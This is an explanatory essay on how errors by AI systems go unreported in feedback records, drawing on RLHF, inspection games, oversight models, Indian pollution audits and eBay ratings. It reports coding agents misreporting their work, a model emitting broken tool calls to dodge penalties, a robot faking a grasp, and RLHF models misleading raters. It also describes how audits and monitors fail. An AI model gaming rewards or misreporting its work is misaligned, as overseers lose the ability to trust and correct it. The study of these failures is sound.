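# Mutually comfortable silence between AI systems and their evaluators

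## What does it mean for AI systems and evaluators to leave errors unreported?

Developers train and judge AI systems on what people and programs record about their output, such as ratings, comparisons, complaints and test results. Errors that nobody reports are missing from these records. Evaluators may leave errors out because checking takes time, objecting is unpleasant, and wrong output often looks right. An AI system trained on the resulting records can come to depend on errors going unreported. "Mutually comfortable silence" is a description of this situation, not an established technical term.

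*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an example involving a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a developer. A developer's server kept failing because its database lacked certain tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before anything queried them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its code only after the developer objected. The code was discarding every database command because each chunk of commands began with a comment. Of 435 work reports that Yang and colleagues annotated, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support.

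That error came to light because one person restarted a server. Suppose instead that the developer believes the report, accepts the code and sends it to a colleague who has other reviews waiting. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, and 35% of those who answered the question said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. One interviewee said lots of people "just rubber stamp" changes. The colleague sees tidy code with a confident summary and approves it. If the developer has an individual plan for GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, the accepted code may then be used for training. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub's policy has covered "outputs accepted or modified by you" unless the user opts out (business plans are exempt). When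 the server next restarts, the tables are still missing. Somebody creates them by hand, but the output is still recorded as accepted in the stored data.

### Evaluators, the feedback record and RLHF

The colleague in this story is an evaluator, which is anyone or anything that judges an AI system's output. Evaluators include paid raters, developers' test teams, users who give a thumbs-up or an irritated reply, and programs. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained coding agents on verdicts from four sources: automated tests, an AI judge that operates a finished web page in a browser, users' replies, and an AI agent that inspects a whole codebase against its specification. The overseer decides how much checking happens and what follows from a reported error. A lone user is both evaluator and overseer, while in a company a reviewer may read the code and a manager may decide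 how many reviews fit into a week. The feedback record is what evaluators leave in storage.

The best-known route from the record back into the AI system is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with a language model that can already follow instructions, and Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the rest roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect judgements. Typically a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one.
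2. They fit a reward model to those judgements. This is a second model, which takes any answer and returns a score for how much people would be likely to prefer it.
3. They optimise the language model against the scores. It produces many answers, the reward model rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable.

In this loop, an answer is checked for truth only if a rater checks it in the first step. Even a careful rater may have no way to report an error. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer is often merely better than the alternative, and both can be wrong. A rater who finds mistakes in both but can only record a preference will still pick one. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and for tasks with checkable results, developers also reward the AI system directly for passing tests. Tests miss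 errors too, and the Qwen Team notes that a wrong solution that passes them reinforces the wrong behaviour.

Users' silence also affects training, though less obviously. The Qwen Team had an AI judge label 535,737 rounds of conversation between senior engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding messages that opened a task, 76.6% of the engineers' replies were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team explains the neutral majority by saying that users go straight to the next request when the assistant has performed correctly, and it treats accepting a result and adding a requirement as "implicit approval". That is probably right for most rounds, but it would be wrong for the database fix. In the team's main training method, responses that drew neutral replies earn no preference reward, but the model still learns to reproduce their text, including wrong answers that drew no comment.

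### Four rates and three silences

How much goes missing depends on four quantities:

**recorded error rate = true error rate × inspection rate × detection rate × reporting rate**

The inspection rate is the chance that somebody checks an output, the detection rate is the chance that the checker notices an error in it, and the reporting rate is the chance that a noticed error gets written down. Take an assistant that gets 20% of its tasks wrong. Its evaluators check half of the outputs, notice 60% of the errors in what they check, and write down half of what they notice:

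20% × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3%

Suppose an AI system makes 200 errors in 1,000 tasks, and only 30 are recorded. The other 170 go unrecorded for different reasons. Nobody checked for 100 of them, someone checked but missed 40, and someone noticed the remaining 30 but didn't report them.

(The equation is exact only when each rate refers to the wrong outputs in particular. If reviewers can sense trouble, they check wrong outputs more often than right ones; if a confident report lowers their guard, less often. It also leaves out false alarms, where an evaluator flags a correct output. Suppose evaluators check half of the 800 correct outputs, flag 5% of those and write down half of the flags. The record then gains 10 spurious errors and shows 4%.)

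Sometimes no person checks an AI system's work because policy forbids it. Newman and colleagues quote the company StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." That leaves review to programs, which may also fail to read what they are supposed to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs, and most of those runs ended in a misleading report of what the agent had covered.

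Whether someone who checks the work notices an error depends on how visible it is. One of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but would have broken the way nearly everyone views their mail. The team realised this only after the code had been added.

Errors that users notice but don't mention are hard to count. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and counted a breakdown only where the developer objected in the conversation. This leaves out developers who quietly rejected the output or repaired it by hand, and Tang, Chen and colleagues expect minor coding errors to be the most undercounted as a result. Other kinds of record catch some of these cases. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the code-editor company Cursor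 measures whether its agent's edits persist in the codebase, which captures deletions the developer never mentions.

Someone who reads only the record sees the product of the four rates and none of the factors. All of these situations produce the same 3%:

| Situation | True error rate | Inspection | Detection | Reporting | Recorded error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good work, fully checked | 3% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
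| Few people look | 20% | 0.15 | 1 | 1 | 3% |
| Few errors get noticed | 20% | 1 | 0.15 | 1 | 3% |
| Few people speak up | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 3% |

An entirely clean record is no more informative, because a zero in any one column is enough to produce it. Telling the rows apart requires information from outside the record, such as the results of a slow second check on a random sample of unflagged outputs.

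Trends have the same ambiguity. Tang and colleagues found that breakdowns per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, which could be because agents improved or because developers stopped bothering to object. The share of complaints about faulty code or a wrong diagnosis fell, while the share about agents misreporting their own work rose. This shift is consistent with agents getting better at programming, but a count of objections can't establish that they did.

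In the worked example, doubling the inspection rate doubles the recorded error rate to 6%, even though the assistant is no worse than before. Anyone whose standing depends on the record therefore has a reason not to inspect the assistant's work.

### What makes the silence mutual

Under-recording becomes mutual when each side gains more reward by leaving an error out of the record. For evaluators, that reward is mostly time and goodwill. Yang and colleagues found that after users challenged a false report, sorting it out took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent activity, excluding the time users spent before each reply. Reviewers at Newman and colleagues' company also felt pressure from authors who "want an approval, they don't want a review". One mentioned needing to merge three changes a week, the sort of figure interviewees thought might count for more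 in performance reviews.

For the AI system, the reward is the number that training assigns, and approved outputs usually get a higher number than flagged ones, whether or not they are correct. The clearest example is from Cursor, which converts users' responses into rewards and can ship a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Composer has to call tools, to read a file for instance, and the engineers at first discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to emit broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. An honest failure would have lowered its reward, whereas a broken call had no effect because the example never reached the training data. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. Because the gap was in a data filter and no user was being lenient, the case documents only the AI system's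 half of the arrangement.

Leaving an error unreported may be comfortable for the AI system and its evaluator, but it usually harms someone later. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI "solver" whose answers an AI "auditor" may flag, and assigns each outcome a value for the humans in charge. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone is worth 1.0, a caught error 0.5, a refusal to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3, and a wrong answer that the auditor misses −1.0. The paper puts more weight on the order of these values than on their sizes, and the order seems right, because an unreported error is worse than no answer for whoever needs the work done.

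### How it differs from noise, collusion and deception

Random label noise largely averages out over many raters, because a rater who misclicks will sometimes reject a right answer and sometimes approve a wrong one. But unreported errors all bias the record in the same direction, so collecting more of the same feedback doesn't correct it. There is some evidence that raters' inconsistency is also biased in one direction. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from an analysis of harm ratings in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Shifts this large are hard to reconcile with errors that cancel. However, the raters were judging harm, so the result doesn't establish that raters tend to be lenient about wrong answers.

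When an AI system and a rater both leave an error unreported, they may not be colluding, because collusion requires some understanding between them. The rater may never discuss the error with the system, and may have left the job by the time training on the ratings begins.

The silence can arise without planned deception, which would require the AI system to have some understanding of the truth and act to hide it. Some systems may do this. But in an early RLHF experiment in 2017, OpenAI used human judgements of what looked correct to train a robot to grasp objects, and the robot learned to block the camera's view of the object with its hand, which looked like a grasp on screen even though the robot wasn't holding anything. People approved what looked like a grasp and training made the approved movements more frequent, which is enough to explain the result.

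*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) documents the same thing in text. People had three to ten minutes to judge answers from language models. After a standard RLHF process, the rate at which they approved incorrect output rose by 24.1% on a question-answering task and 18.3% on a programming task, though the models had become no better at either. The developers did not intend this. Agarwal and colleagues' definition of "incentivized" covers such cases, since it says that training incentivizes a behaviour when it locally raises that behaviour's probability, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. An AI system can "do better" in that sense by keeping an error out of the record.

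### A weak claim and a strong claim

The weak claim is that errors enter the feedback record less often than they occur. This is hardly in doubt, since nobody checks everything. It is uncertain how large the gap is and which of the three rates mainly causes it.

The strong claim is that the arrangement is stable and sustains itself. On this view, lenient evaluators approve some errors, training makes those kinds of errors more common, and overseers who see a clean record conclude that they can safely check less. If checking becomes stricter for a while, pressures on both sides restore the old arrangement. Finding many unreported errors would not establish this, because the number could be large without the arrangement sustaining itself. It needs evidence of change over time, for example that checking falls off after a run of approvals, or that errors return once a burst of inspection ends.

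There are fairly good reasons to doubt the strong claim. Wrong code tends to fail eventually where people can see it. The engineers in the Qwen Team's data also spoke up, with negative replies outnumbering positive ones by almost six to one. Theory offers the claim only partial support, since the two sides in Agarwal and colleagues' game generally don't settle into the equilibrium with some misbehaviour and some checking.

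## When does it pay an overseer not to look?

An overseer who checks an AI system's output gains only if the output is bad. When bad outputs are rare, the expected benefit of checking is worth less than the effort, and the overseer does better not to look. But how rare they are depends partly on how often the overseer looks. Economists study this circularity with the inspection game, in which one player chooses whether to break a rule and the other chooses whether to spend effort checking.

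In 1968 the economist Gary Becker modelled offenders as comparing the gain from a crime with the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is fixed, a heavier punishment always deters. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, follow the political scientist George Tsebelis in pointing out that inspectors calculate too. They compare the situation to a penalty kick, where the goalkeeper wants to dive to the side the ball goes and the kicker wants to send it to the other, so neither can safely favour one side. Likewise, inspectors want to check only when there is an offence to find, and offenders want to offend only when nobody checks. In the only stable outcome, each side varies its choices at a rate that leaves the other indifferent. The offence rate then equals the cost of an inspection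 divided by the reward for a catch, and the inspection rate equals the gain from offending divided by the punishment.

### The solver–auditor game

Agarwal and colleagues adapt this to AI training, where the solver is the potential offender and the auditor is the inspector. An audit submits the solver's answer to a more thorough check, such as a debate between AI systems. Training assigns rewards to both players.

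| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| p_align | Chance that the solver's output is good | to be worked out |
| p_audit | Chance that the auditor audits it | to be worked out |
| r_A | Solver's reward if an audit finds the output good, or if there is no audit | only the gap r_A − r_M matters: 1 |
| r_M | Solver's reward if an audit finds the output bad | as above |
| Ω | Extra gain to the solver from a bad output | 0.3 |
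| r_catch | Auditor's reward for catching a bad output | 1 |
| r_audit | Auditor's cost for any audit | 0.2 |
| r_fp | Auditor's further cost for a false alarm, meaning an audit of a good output | 0.3 |

Ω stands for anything other than the audit that makes a bad output attractive. Agarwal and colleagues include it because ordinary RLHF can favour a plausible wrong answer over an admission of uncertainty.

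A bad output brings the solver Ω for certain, but with probability p_audit it costs the solver the gap between r_A and r_M. The advantage of producing a good output is therefore

p_audit × (r_A − r_M) − Ω

If this is positive, training pushes the solver towards good outputs, and if it is negative, towards bad ones. An audit pays the auditor r_catch when the output is bad and costs r_fp when it is good, and the auditor pays r_audit either way. The expected gain from an audit comes to

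r_catch − r_audit − p_align × (r_catch + r_fp)

Suppose that a catch is worth more than an audit costs, and that Ω is positive but smaller than the penalty gap. Then neither player can settle on one action. If the solver always behaves, auditing is a waste, but once auditing stops, misbehaving pays. The equilibrium is the point at which both expressions equal zero:

p_align = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

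p_audit = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

How often each player chooses an action depends only on the other player's payoffs. The share of bad outputs, 1 − p_align, is (r_audit + r_fp) / (r_catch + r_fp). This is also the auditor's break-even point, so an auditor who expects a smaller share does better not to look. If there is no penalty for false alarms, the formula reduces to the older one from the inspection game, the auditor's loss from a check divided by its reward for a catch.

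### Why heavier penalties clean the record and not the work

With the values in the table, p_align is 0.8 / 1.3, or about 62%, so 38% of outputs are bad. The auditor audits 30% of them. In the basic model, every audit reaches the right verdict and every verdict is recorded, so 11.5% of all outputs are recorded as bad. Another 27% are bad but unrecorded.

Now suppose the developers, unhappy with these figures, double the penalty gap.

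| Change | Bad outputs | Audited | Recorded as bad | Bad and unrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 30% | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| Penalty gap doubled, to 2 | 38.5% | 15% | 5.8% | 32.7% |
| Solver's gain Ω doubled, to 0.6 | 38.5% | 60% | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| Cost of an audit halved, to 0.1 | 30.8% | 30% | 9.2% | 21.5% |
| Reward for a catch doubled, to 2 | 21.7% | 30% | 6.5% | 15.2% |

Under the heavier penalty, recorded errors fall by half, but the true error rate does not change. Each audit deters the solver more, so the auditor can keep the solver indifferent with fewer audits and cuts back. Game theorists call this the paradox of penalties. Someone who sees only the record would probably call the reform a success. On the record, it looks slightly better than doubling the reward for a catch, which does prevent errors.

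How rewarding or unpleasant the overseer finds checking determines the true error rate. The overseer's loss from a false alarm matters as much as the burden of the audit itself. If the overseer lost nothing by querying a good answer, the share of bad outputs in the example would fall from 38.5% to 20%.

Imperfect audits make things worse. Agarwal and colleagues extend the model to an examination that sometimes reaches the wrong verdict, with the auditor's reward depending on that verdict. If the payoffs stay the same and the examination condemns 60% of the bad outputs it sees and 5% of the good ones, the equilibrium share of bad outputs rises to 61%, because auditing is less rewarding and bad outputs must be more common before it is worthwhile. The audit rate also rises, to 55%, because each audit is less of a threat. About 41% of all outputs are bad and unrecorded, even though the auditor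 audits almost twice as often.

### Complete silence and tolerated error

All of this assumes that the auditor gains more from catching an error than it loses by auditing. Otherwise, the game has a simpler equilibrium in which the solver always misbehaves and the auditor never audits. Every output is bad, but the audit record is empty. Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, since an audit would find an error but leave the auditor worse off.

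This condition can arise in ordinary work, because the reward that matters is the auditor's own, and it can be tiny even when the error is serious for someone else. The code reviewers in Newman and colleagues' survey who felt pressure to approve changes quickly faced the consequences of each objection themselves, while much of the benefit went to future users of the code.

Overseers may also look at the record but act only when recorded errors pass a threshold. Suppose a company investigates when recorded errors exceed 5% of outputs. If 30% of errors reach the record, the true rate can climb to 5% / 0.3, or nearly 17%, before the company investigates. If only 15% reach it, as in the earlier worked example, the same threshold allows a true rate of 33%. Changing the penalties can also bring recorded errors below the threshold while many outputs are still bad. In the solver–auditor example,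 widening the penalty gap from 1 to 2.4 lowers the audit rate to 12.5% and recorded errors to 4.8%, so the company would stop investigating with 38.5% of outputs still bad.

*Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2016) describes an equilibrium in which an overseer, here an employer, knowingly tolerates some shirking by an employee. The employee receives a wage of 20 unless an inspection finds shirking. Working costs the employee 15 and brings the employer 40, and an inspection costs the employer 15. In the one-round equilibrium, the employer inspects with probability 75% and the employee shirks with probability 75%. If they meet repeatedly, they can instead settle on an arrangement in which the employer never inspects and the employee shirks only in every nth round. If the employee shirks at any other time, or the employer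 ever inspects, both return to the one-round equilibrium for good.

This arrangement depends on letting the employee shirk occasionally. With the constants that Nosenzo and colleagues add to keep earnings positive, the employee averages 20 points a round in the one-round equilibrium, the same as for working every round without inspections. Without the permitted shirking, the employee would therefore have nothing to lose by cheating. If each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, their conditions allow an arrangement in which the employee shirks only once in seven rounds. The employer then averages about 39 points a round and the employee about 22, compared with 15 and 20 in the one-round equilibrium.

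This is probably the closest the theory comes to a mutually comfortable silence, since both sides prefer it and an inspection would end it. It may not transfer well to AI systems, though. The employer in this game can enforce the quota without inspecting, because the round's earnings show whether the employee shirked. An overseer who doesn't check an AI system's work may never find out how much of it is wrong. Also, a system trained with rewards for one answer at a time has no stake in later rounds, so the threat of ending the arrangement would not deter it.

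### Do the players reach the equilibrium?

An equilibrium is a point that neither player wants to leave, but players who start elsewhere won't necessarily reach it. Agarwal and colleagues find that the mixed equilibrium is generally "not a stable attractor" for systems that learn by gradual adjustment, and that some combinations of behaviour may be impossible to produce with any setting of the models' weights.

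The two incentive expressions show why. When the solver behaves well and the auditor seldom looks, the solver gains by misbehaving, so errors increase. Once errors pass the break-even point, the auditor gains by checking, so audits increase until the solver no longer gains by misbehaving. Errors then decline, auditing stops being worthwhile, and the cycle can begin again. The record is nearly empty for most of this cycle because it fills up only when errors and audits are both frequent. It looks the same whether the solver is behaving well or errors have spread and nobody has begun to check. Agarwal and colleagues respond by changing the rewards during training, which reduced wrong answers in a coding experiment.

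Complete silence is stable when a catch is worth less than an audit costs. Auditing then has a negative expected gain, however many outputs are bad, so a learning auditor will check less and less. Once audits are rare enough, the solver will drift towards constant misbehaviour. The game therefore supports the strong claim that silence sustains itself, but only under this condition. When a catch is worth more than an audit costs, the game predicts something closer to periodic scandals.

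Rauhut and Junker found similar cycles in simulations. Their simulated offenders and inspectors estimated each other's behaviour by averaging their own past encounters, and chose the option with the highest expected payoff. Over 1,000 rounds, offence and inspection rates swung widely around the equilibrium, though their averages matched it. Adding random noise to the decisions made the swings fade quickly and, contrary to the paradox, made offenders respond to the size of the punishment.

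People in laboratories behave more like the noisy version. In Rauhut and Junker's experiments, 196 subjects played 30 rounds. Half were inspectors, and the other half could steal from one another money they had earned in a quiz. A theft gained the thief 5 points. The fine was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. In theory, the higher fine should have left theft at 50% and cut inspections from 83% to 20%. In the sessions that started with the low fine, the middle half of the round-by-round theft rates fell from 54–66% under the low fine to 33–46% under the high one. The middle half of the inspection rates fell from 48–56% to 31–40%. Inspectors checked less when the fine rose, as the paradox requires, but the drop was much smaller than predicted, and theft fell too. Rauhut (2009) adds in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that people learn only slowly in such games.

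Other experiments found the same mixture of strategic and ordinary responses:

- Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, raised the inspectors' rewards in a similar game with 200 subjects. Theft fell, as the theory predicts. Inspections rose, although the theory says they should not.
- Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, tested fines for violations and bonuses for compliance. Fines deterred violations. Bonuses should in theory have encouraged them, but their effect was much weaker than predicted.
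- In the repeated employer–employee game of 2016, 17 pairs played at least 70 rounds without extra rewards or sanctions. Employers inspected 70% of the time, close to the predicted 75%, but employees shirked only 46% of the time.

The last result is also evidence against the tacit bargain in which nobody inspects. These pairs could have reached that bargain, and both sides would have been better off, yet on average employers inspected in most rounds.

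The paradox of penalties is therefore better read as a warning about one side effect of penalties than as a prediction that they will fail. Human overseers probably relax when they believe an AI system has strong reasons to behave, but perhaps not enough to cancel the penalties' benefit. Experiments on people can't show whether AI systems in training respond like people or like the noise-free simulated players.

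### Inspectors who gain from silence

So far the auditor has had no reason to hide an error after finding it. Two classic papers drop this assumption. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), Becker and George Stigler considered enforcers whom offenders can bribe. Their best-known remedy is to pay enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that a bribe isn't worth the risk of dismissal. The harder corruption is to detect, the larger this premium must be. If taking a bribe of 1,000 carries a 10% chance of dismissal, the premium must be worth at least 10,000 for an official to refuse on financial grounds alone.

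In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), Jean Tirole describes a principal who hires a supervisor to report on an agent. The supervisor may find evidence the agent would pay to suppress. To get it, the principal must make reporting worth at least as much to the supervisor as the agent would pay for silence, which makes supervision more expensive and can make it less useful.

In a software company, the three parties could be a manager, a code reviewer and a coding agent. The agent doesn't need to bribe the reviewer, who already gains from silence by saving time and avoiding an argument. By Tirole's logic, the manager still has to make an honest report worth more to the reviewer than a quick approval. But that logic doesn't cover a reviewer who never looked and so has nothing to suppress.

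*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2014) shows a problem with the obvious solution of paying an overseer for each error found. In its model, an authority sees only the number of offenders an inspector detects, not how hard the inspector looked or how many people offended. Potential offenders, however, know their chances of getting caught. In a simple version, an inspector who detects a share p of offences deters a share p of the population, so detected offenders make up p × (1 − p) of the population. Inspectors who catch 20% and 80% of offences therefore both detect 16% of the population, although 80% of people offend under the first and 20% under the second.

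The authority has to pay both inspectors the same, even though the lax one has done less work. In this version, no payment based on detections can induce a self-interested inspector to catch more than half of offences, so at least half of the population offends. Doubling the fine deters more people at any given level of inspection, but it also halves the highest level of inspection the authority can buy, so the minimum offence rate stays at 50%. With other distributions of the gains from offending, a higher fine can even reduce deterrence.

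The result changes for inspectors who care a lot about preventing offences. They choose the strict regime without much payment, and a larger bounty makes them inspect less, because they need some offences to detect. Bounties for AI errors might have the same effect on a conscientious test team, if the system's error rate depends on how closely the team checks.

### When looking less is right

An overseer who rarely looks may also be doing the job well. Nosenzo and colleagues' 2016 experiment included a version in which employers could reward employees without inspecting them first. Inspections fell to 32% and shirking fell to 15%, both well below the rates in the basic game. (Employers could still see what employees had done from the round's earnings.)

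*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) sets out conditions under which an AI agent's autonomy is safe for the human in charge. At each step the agent proposes an action and chooses to "play" (go ahead) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise the action goes ahead. The human can't override an agent that plays, so safety depends on the agent asking when it should.

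Overman and Bayati's main theorem says that if switching from asking to playing benefits the agent, it can't make the human worse off. This requires two conditions:

1. The game must be a Markov potential game. This means that a single shared function tracks both players' incentives: whenever either player changes strategy, that player's gain or loss equals the change in the function.
2. The human must not benefit from the agent's questions in some way that the shared function leaves out. Overman and Bayati call this the ask-burden assumption.

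The proof is short. If playing benefits the agent, the shared function must have risen. The human's outcome changes by the same amount plus a private term. The second condition prevents that term from falling, so the human's outcome can't fall either.

The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two players an identical reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for asking and overseeing. If any safe way of playing exists, there is one that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce the burden further alone without giving up safety. Overman and Bayati trained language models to play both the agent and the human overseer on simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. At risky steps the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer oversaw 99.8% of the time. At safe steps the rates fell to 3.9% and 2.7%. Because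 the rewards already encoded where the risks were and how large, the experiment shows that the two models can learn to coordinate, but not that a human overseer would know which steps are risky.

The solver–auditor game fails the shared-reward condition because the solver gains Ω and the people in charge do not. Even small departures from this condition can weaken the guarantee substantially. If each player's reward contains a private part of at most κ per step, a change that benefits the agent can lower the human's total reward by up to 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight each step's reward carries relative to the step before. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 400κ. This is a worst case, but an agent that gains even slightly from approval of bad work could do considerable damage over a long task.

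Shared rewards may not be enough either, if the agent knows something that the human doesn't. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. If the shelf is sound, the retrieval is worth 430 to the operator. If a bracket is failing, it is worth −840. The operator puts the chance of a failing bracket at 30%, so the expected value is

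0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

This is positive, so the operator would let the robot proceed even if it asked. The robot's sensors have detected the failing bracket, but asking carries a penalty of 100 and the robot expects that asking would change nothing, so it doesn't ask. The load falls, even though both players had the same goal and each responded sensibly to the other.

The failure disappears if both sides understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard. The operator can then infer from a question that the bracket is failing, and stops the retrieval. In Tong's model, the robot is only 50% sure that the operator would want to stop in that case, but the arrangement still gains the team 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100), or 96, compared with never asking, averaged over sound and failing shelves.

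Without such an understanding, the operator can still learn from accidents. In the example, the operator starts to oversee once the perceived chance of a hazard exceeds about 34%, and a single toppled load would raise it above that level. Tong shows that when outcomes reveal less, the expected number of rounds before oversight starts grows roughly in inverse proportion to how much each outcome reveals. An agent whose mistakes look almost the same as its successes could therefore go unchecked for a long time, even if the overseer learns from everything visible.

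## Has the same pattern been measured among people?

Overseers outside AI can also gain from a clean record, and in a few cases researchers have compared such a record with a second measurement. The most thorough comparison is of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the firm, so a firm with a reputation for strictness can expect to lose customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of this system in a two-year experiment on 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

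To check the plants' actual pollution, researchers sent independent engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same spots, usually within a few weeks. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but in the repeat measurements, or backchecks, 59% did. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between three quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. The gap was smaller across all pollutants, where 44.3% of backchecks and 15.5% of audit readings exceeded the limit, which means auditors reported roughly a third of violations.

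Some of the missing violations were probably never measured. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper one cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors did, as you would expect if auditors wrote down a figure just below the limit without taking a sample. Other auditors may have measured a violation and changed the number. The missing violations are therefore a mixture of low inspection and low reporting, and the data can't separate the two.

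The regulator considered the audits too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. But it punished violations it found by other means. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once, so plants had good reason to want a clean report.

For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the reform changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
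- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges backchecked 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the reformed plants, so the reform probably didn't just attract more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each part contributed, because they introduced the first three parts together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay helped.

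About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. However, the share of readings within the limit barely rose. Only the worst polluters cut back, probably because the regulator tolerated smaller violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases above ten times the limit.

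This fits the inspection game's prediction that the true violation rate depends on what inspectors gain from looking. The reform changed the auditors' rewards but not the penalties for plants.

In AI, the closest counterpart to the plant is a developer that hires and pays the people who test its model, since the model doesn't choose or pay its evaluators. A false report in Gujarat left the plant about as dirty as before, whereas training a model on a wrong approval makes similar errors more likely.

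### Buyers and sellers on eBay

eBay used to let the buyer and the seller in each sale rate one another as positive, neutral or negative, and more than 99% of ratings were positive. Dellarocas and Wood (2006), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, estimated how many sales had really gone well, using 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002.

Their method treats a missing rating as information. In these auctions, buyers left no rating 26% of the time when the seller rated them positively, but 71% of the time when the seller's rating was neutral or negative. Silence evidently tends to accompany problems with a transaction, though many of the sellers who gave neutral or negative ratings were complaining about buyers who never paid.

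Dellarocas and Wood assume that a sale leaves each side satisfied, mildly dissatisfied or very dissatisfied, and that each side either reports this honestly or says nothing. Three ratings plus silence on each side give 16 possible combinations, and the data show how common each one is. The share of auctions with two positive ratings, for instance, should equal

P(both satisfied) × satisfied buyers' reporting rate × satisfied sellers' reporting rate

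The 16 equations of this kind contain 15 unknowns, so it is possible to search for the values that best fit the data. A fuller version of the model adds the timing of ratings and lets one side's rating affect the other's. It gives these estimates for buyers:

| Buyer's experience | Share of sales | Chance of reporting it, if the seller hasn't yet rated |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 78.9% | 68% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 3% |
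| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 79% |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 52% to 97%. Still, the silence clearly comes mainly from buyers who were only a little unhappy. About 21% of buyers were dissatisfied, but buyers left a neutral or negative rating after only 0.7% of sales, so overall about 3% of dissatisfied buyers reported it. The true rate could be lower, because the model doesn't allow for buyers who left a polite positive rating after a bad experience.

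On these estimates, about 63% of the buyers who said nothing were dissatisfied. This casts doubt on reading silence as approval, as the Qwen Team did with some of its engineers' neutral replies. The figure doesn't carry over to coding assistants, though. Satisfied eBay buyers usually left a rating, so silence suggested dissatisfaction, whereas users of coding assistants seldom praise anything.

Fear of retaliation and goodwill both discouraged negative ratings on eBay. After a buyer left a negative rating, a very dissatisfied seller became about five times as likely, at any given moment, to leave one too. After a positive rating, such a seller became only a quarter as likely to complain. Mildly dissatisfied buyers also complained less once the seller had praised them, but very dissatisfied buyers complained more, presumably because a seller who had already rated them could no longer retaliate.

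*Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study* (Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, 2018) found in later data on electronics sales that sellers gave a neutral or negative rating in reply to 37% of neutral or negative ratings, but to only 0.04% of positive ones. eBay said in January 2008 that buyers were "more afraid than ever to leave honest, accurate feedback", and from May it allowed sellers to leave only positive ratings.

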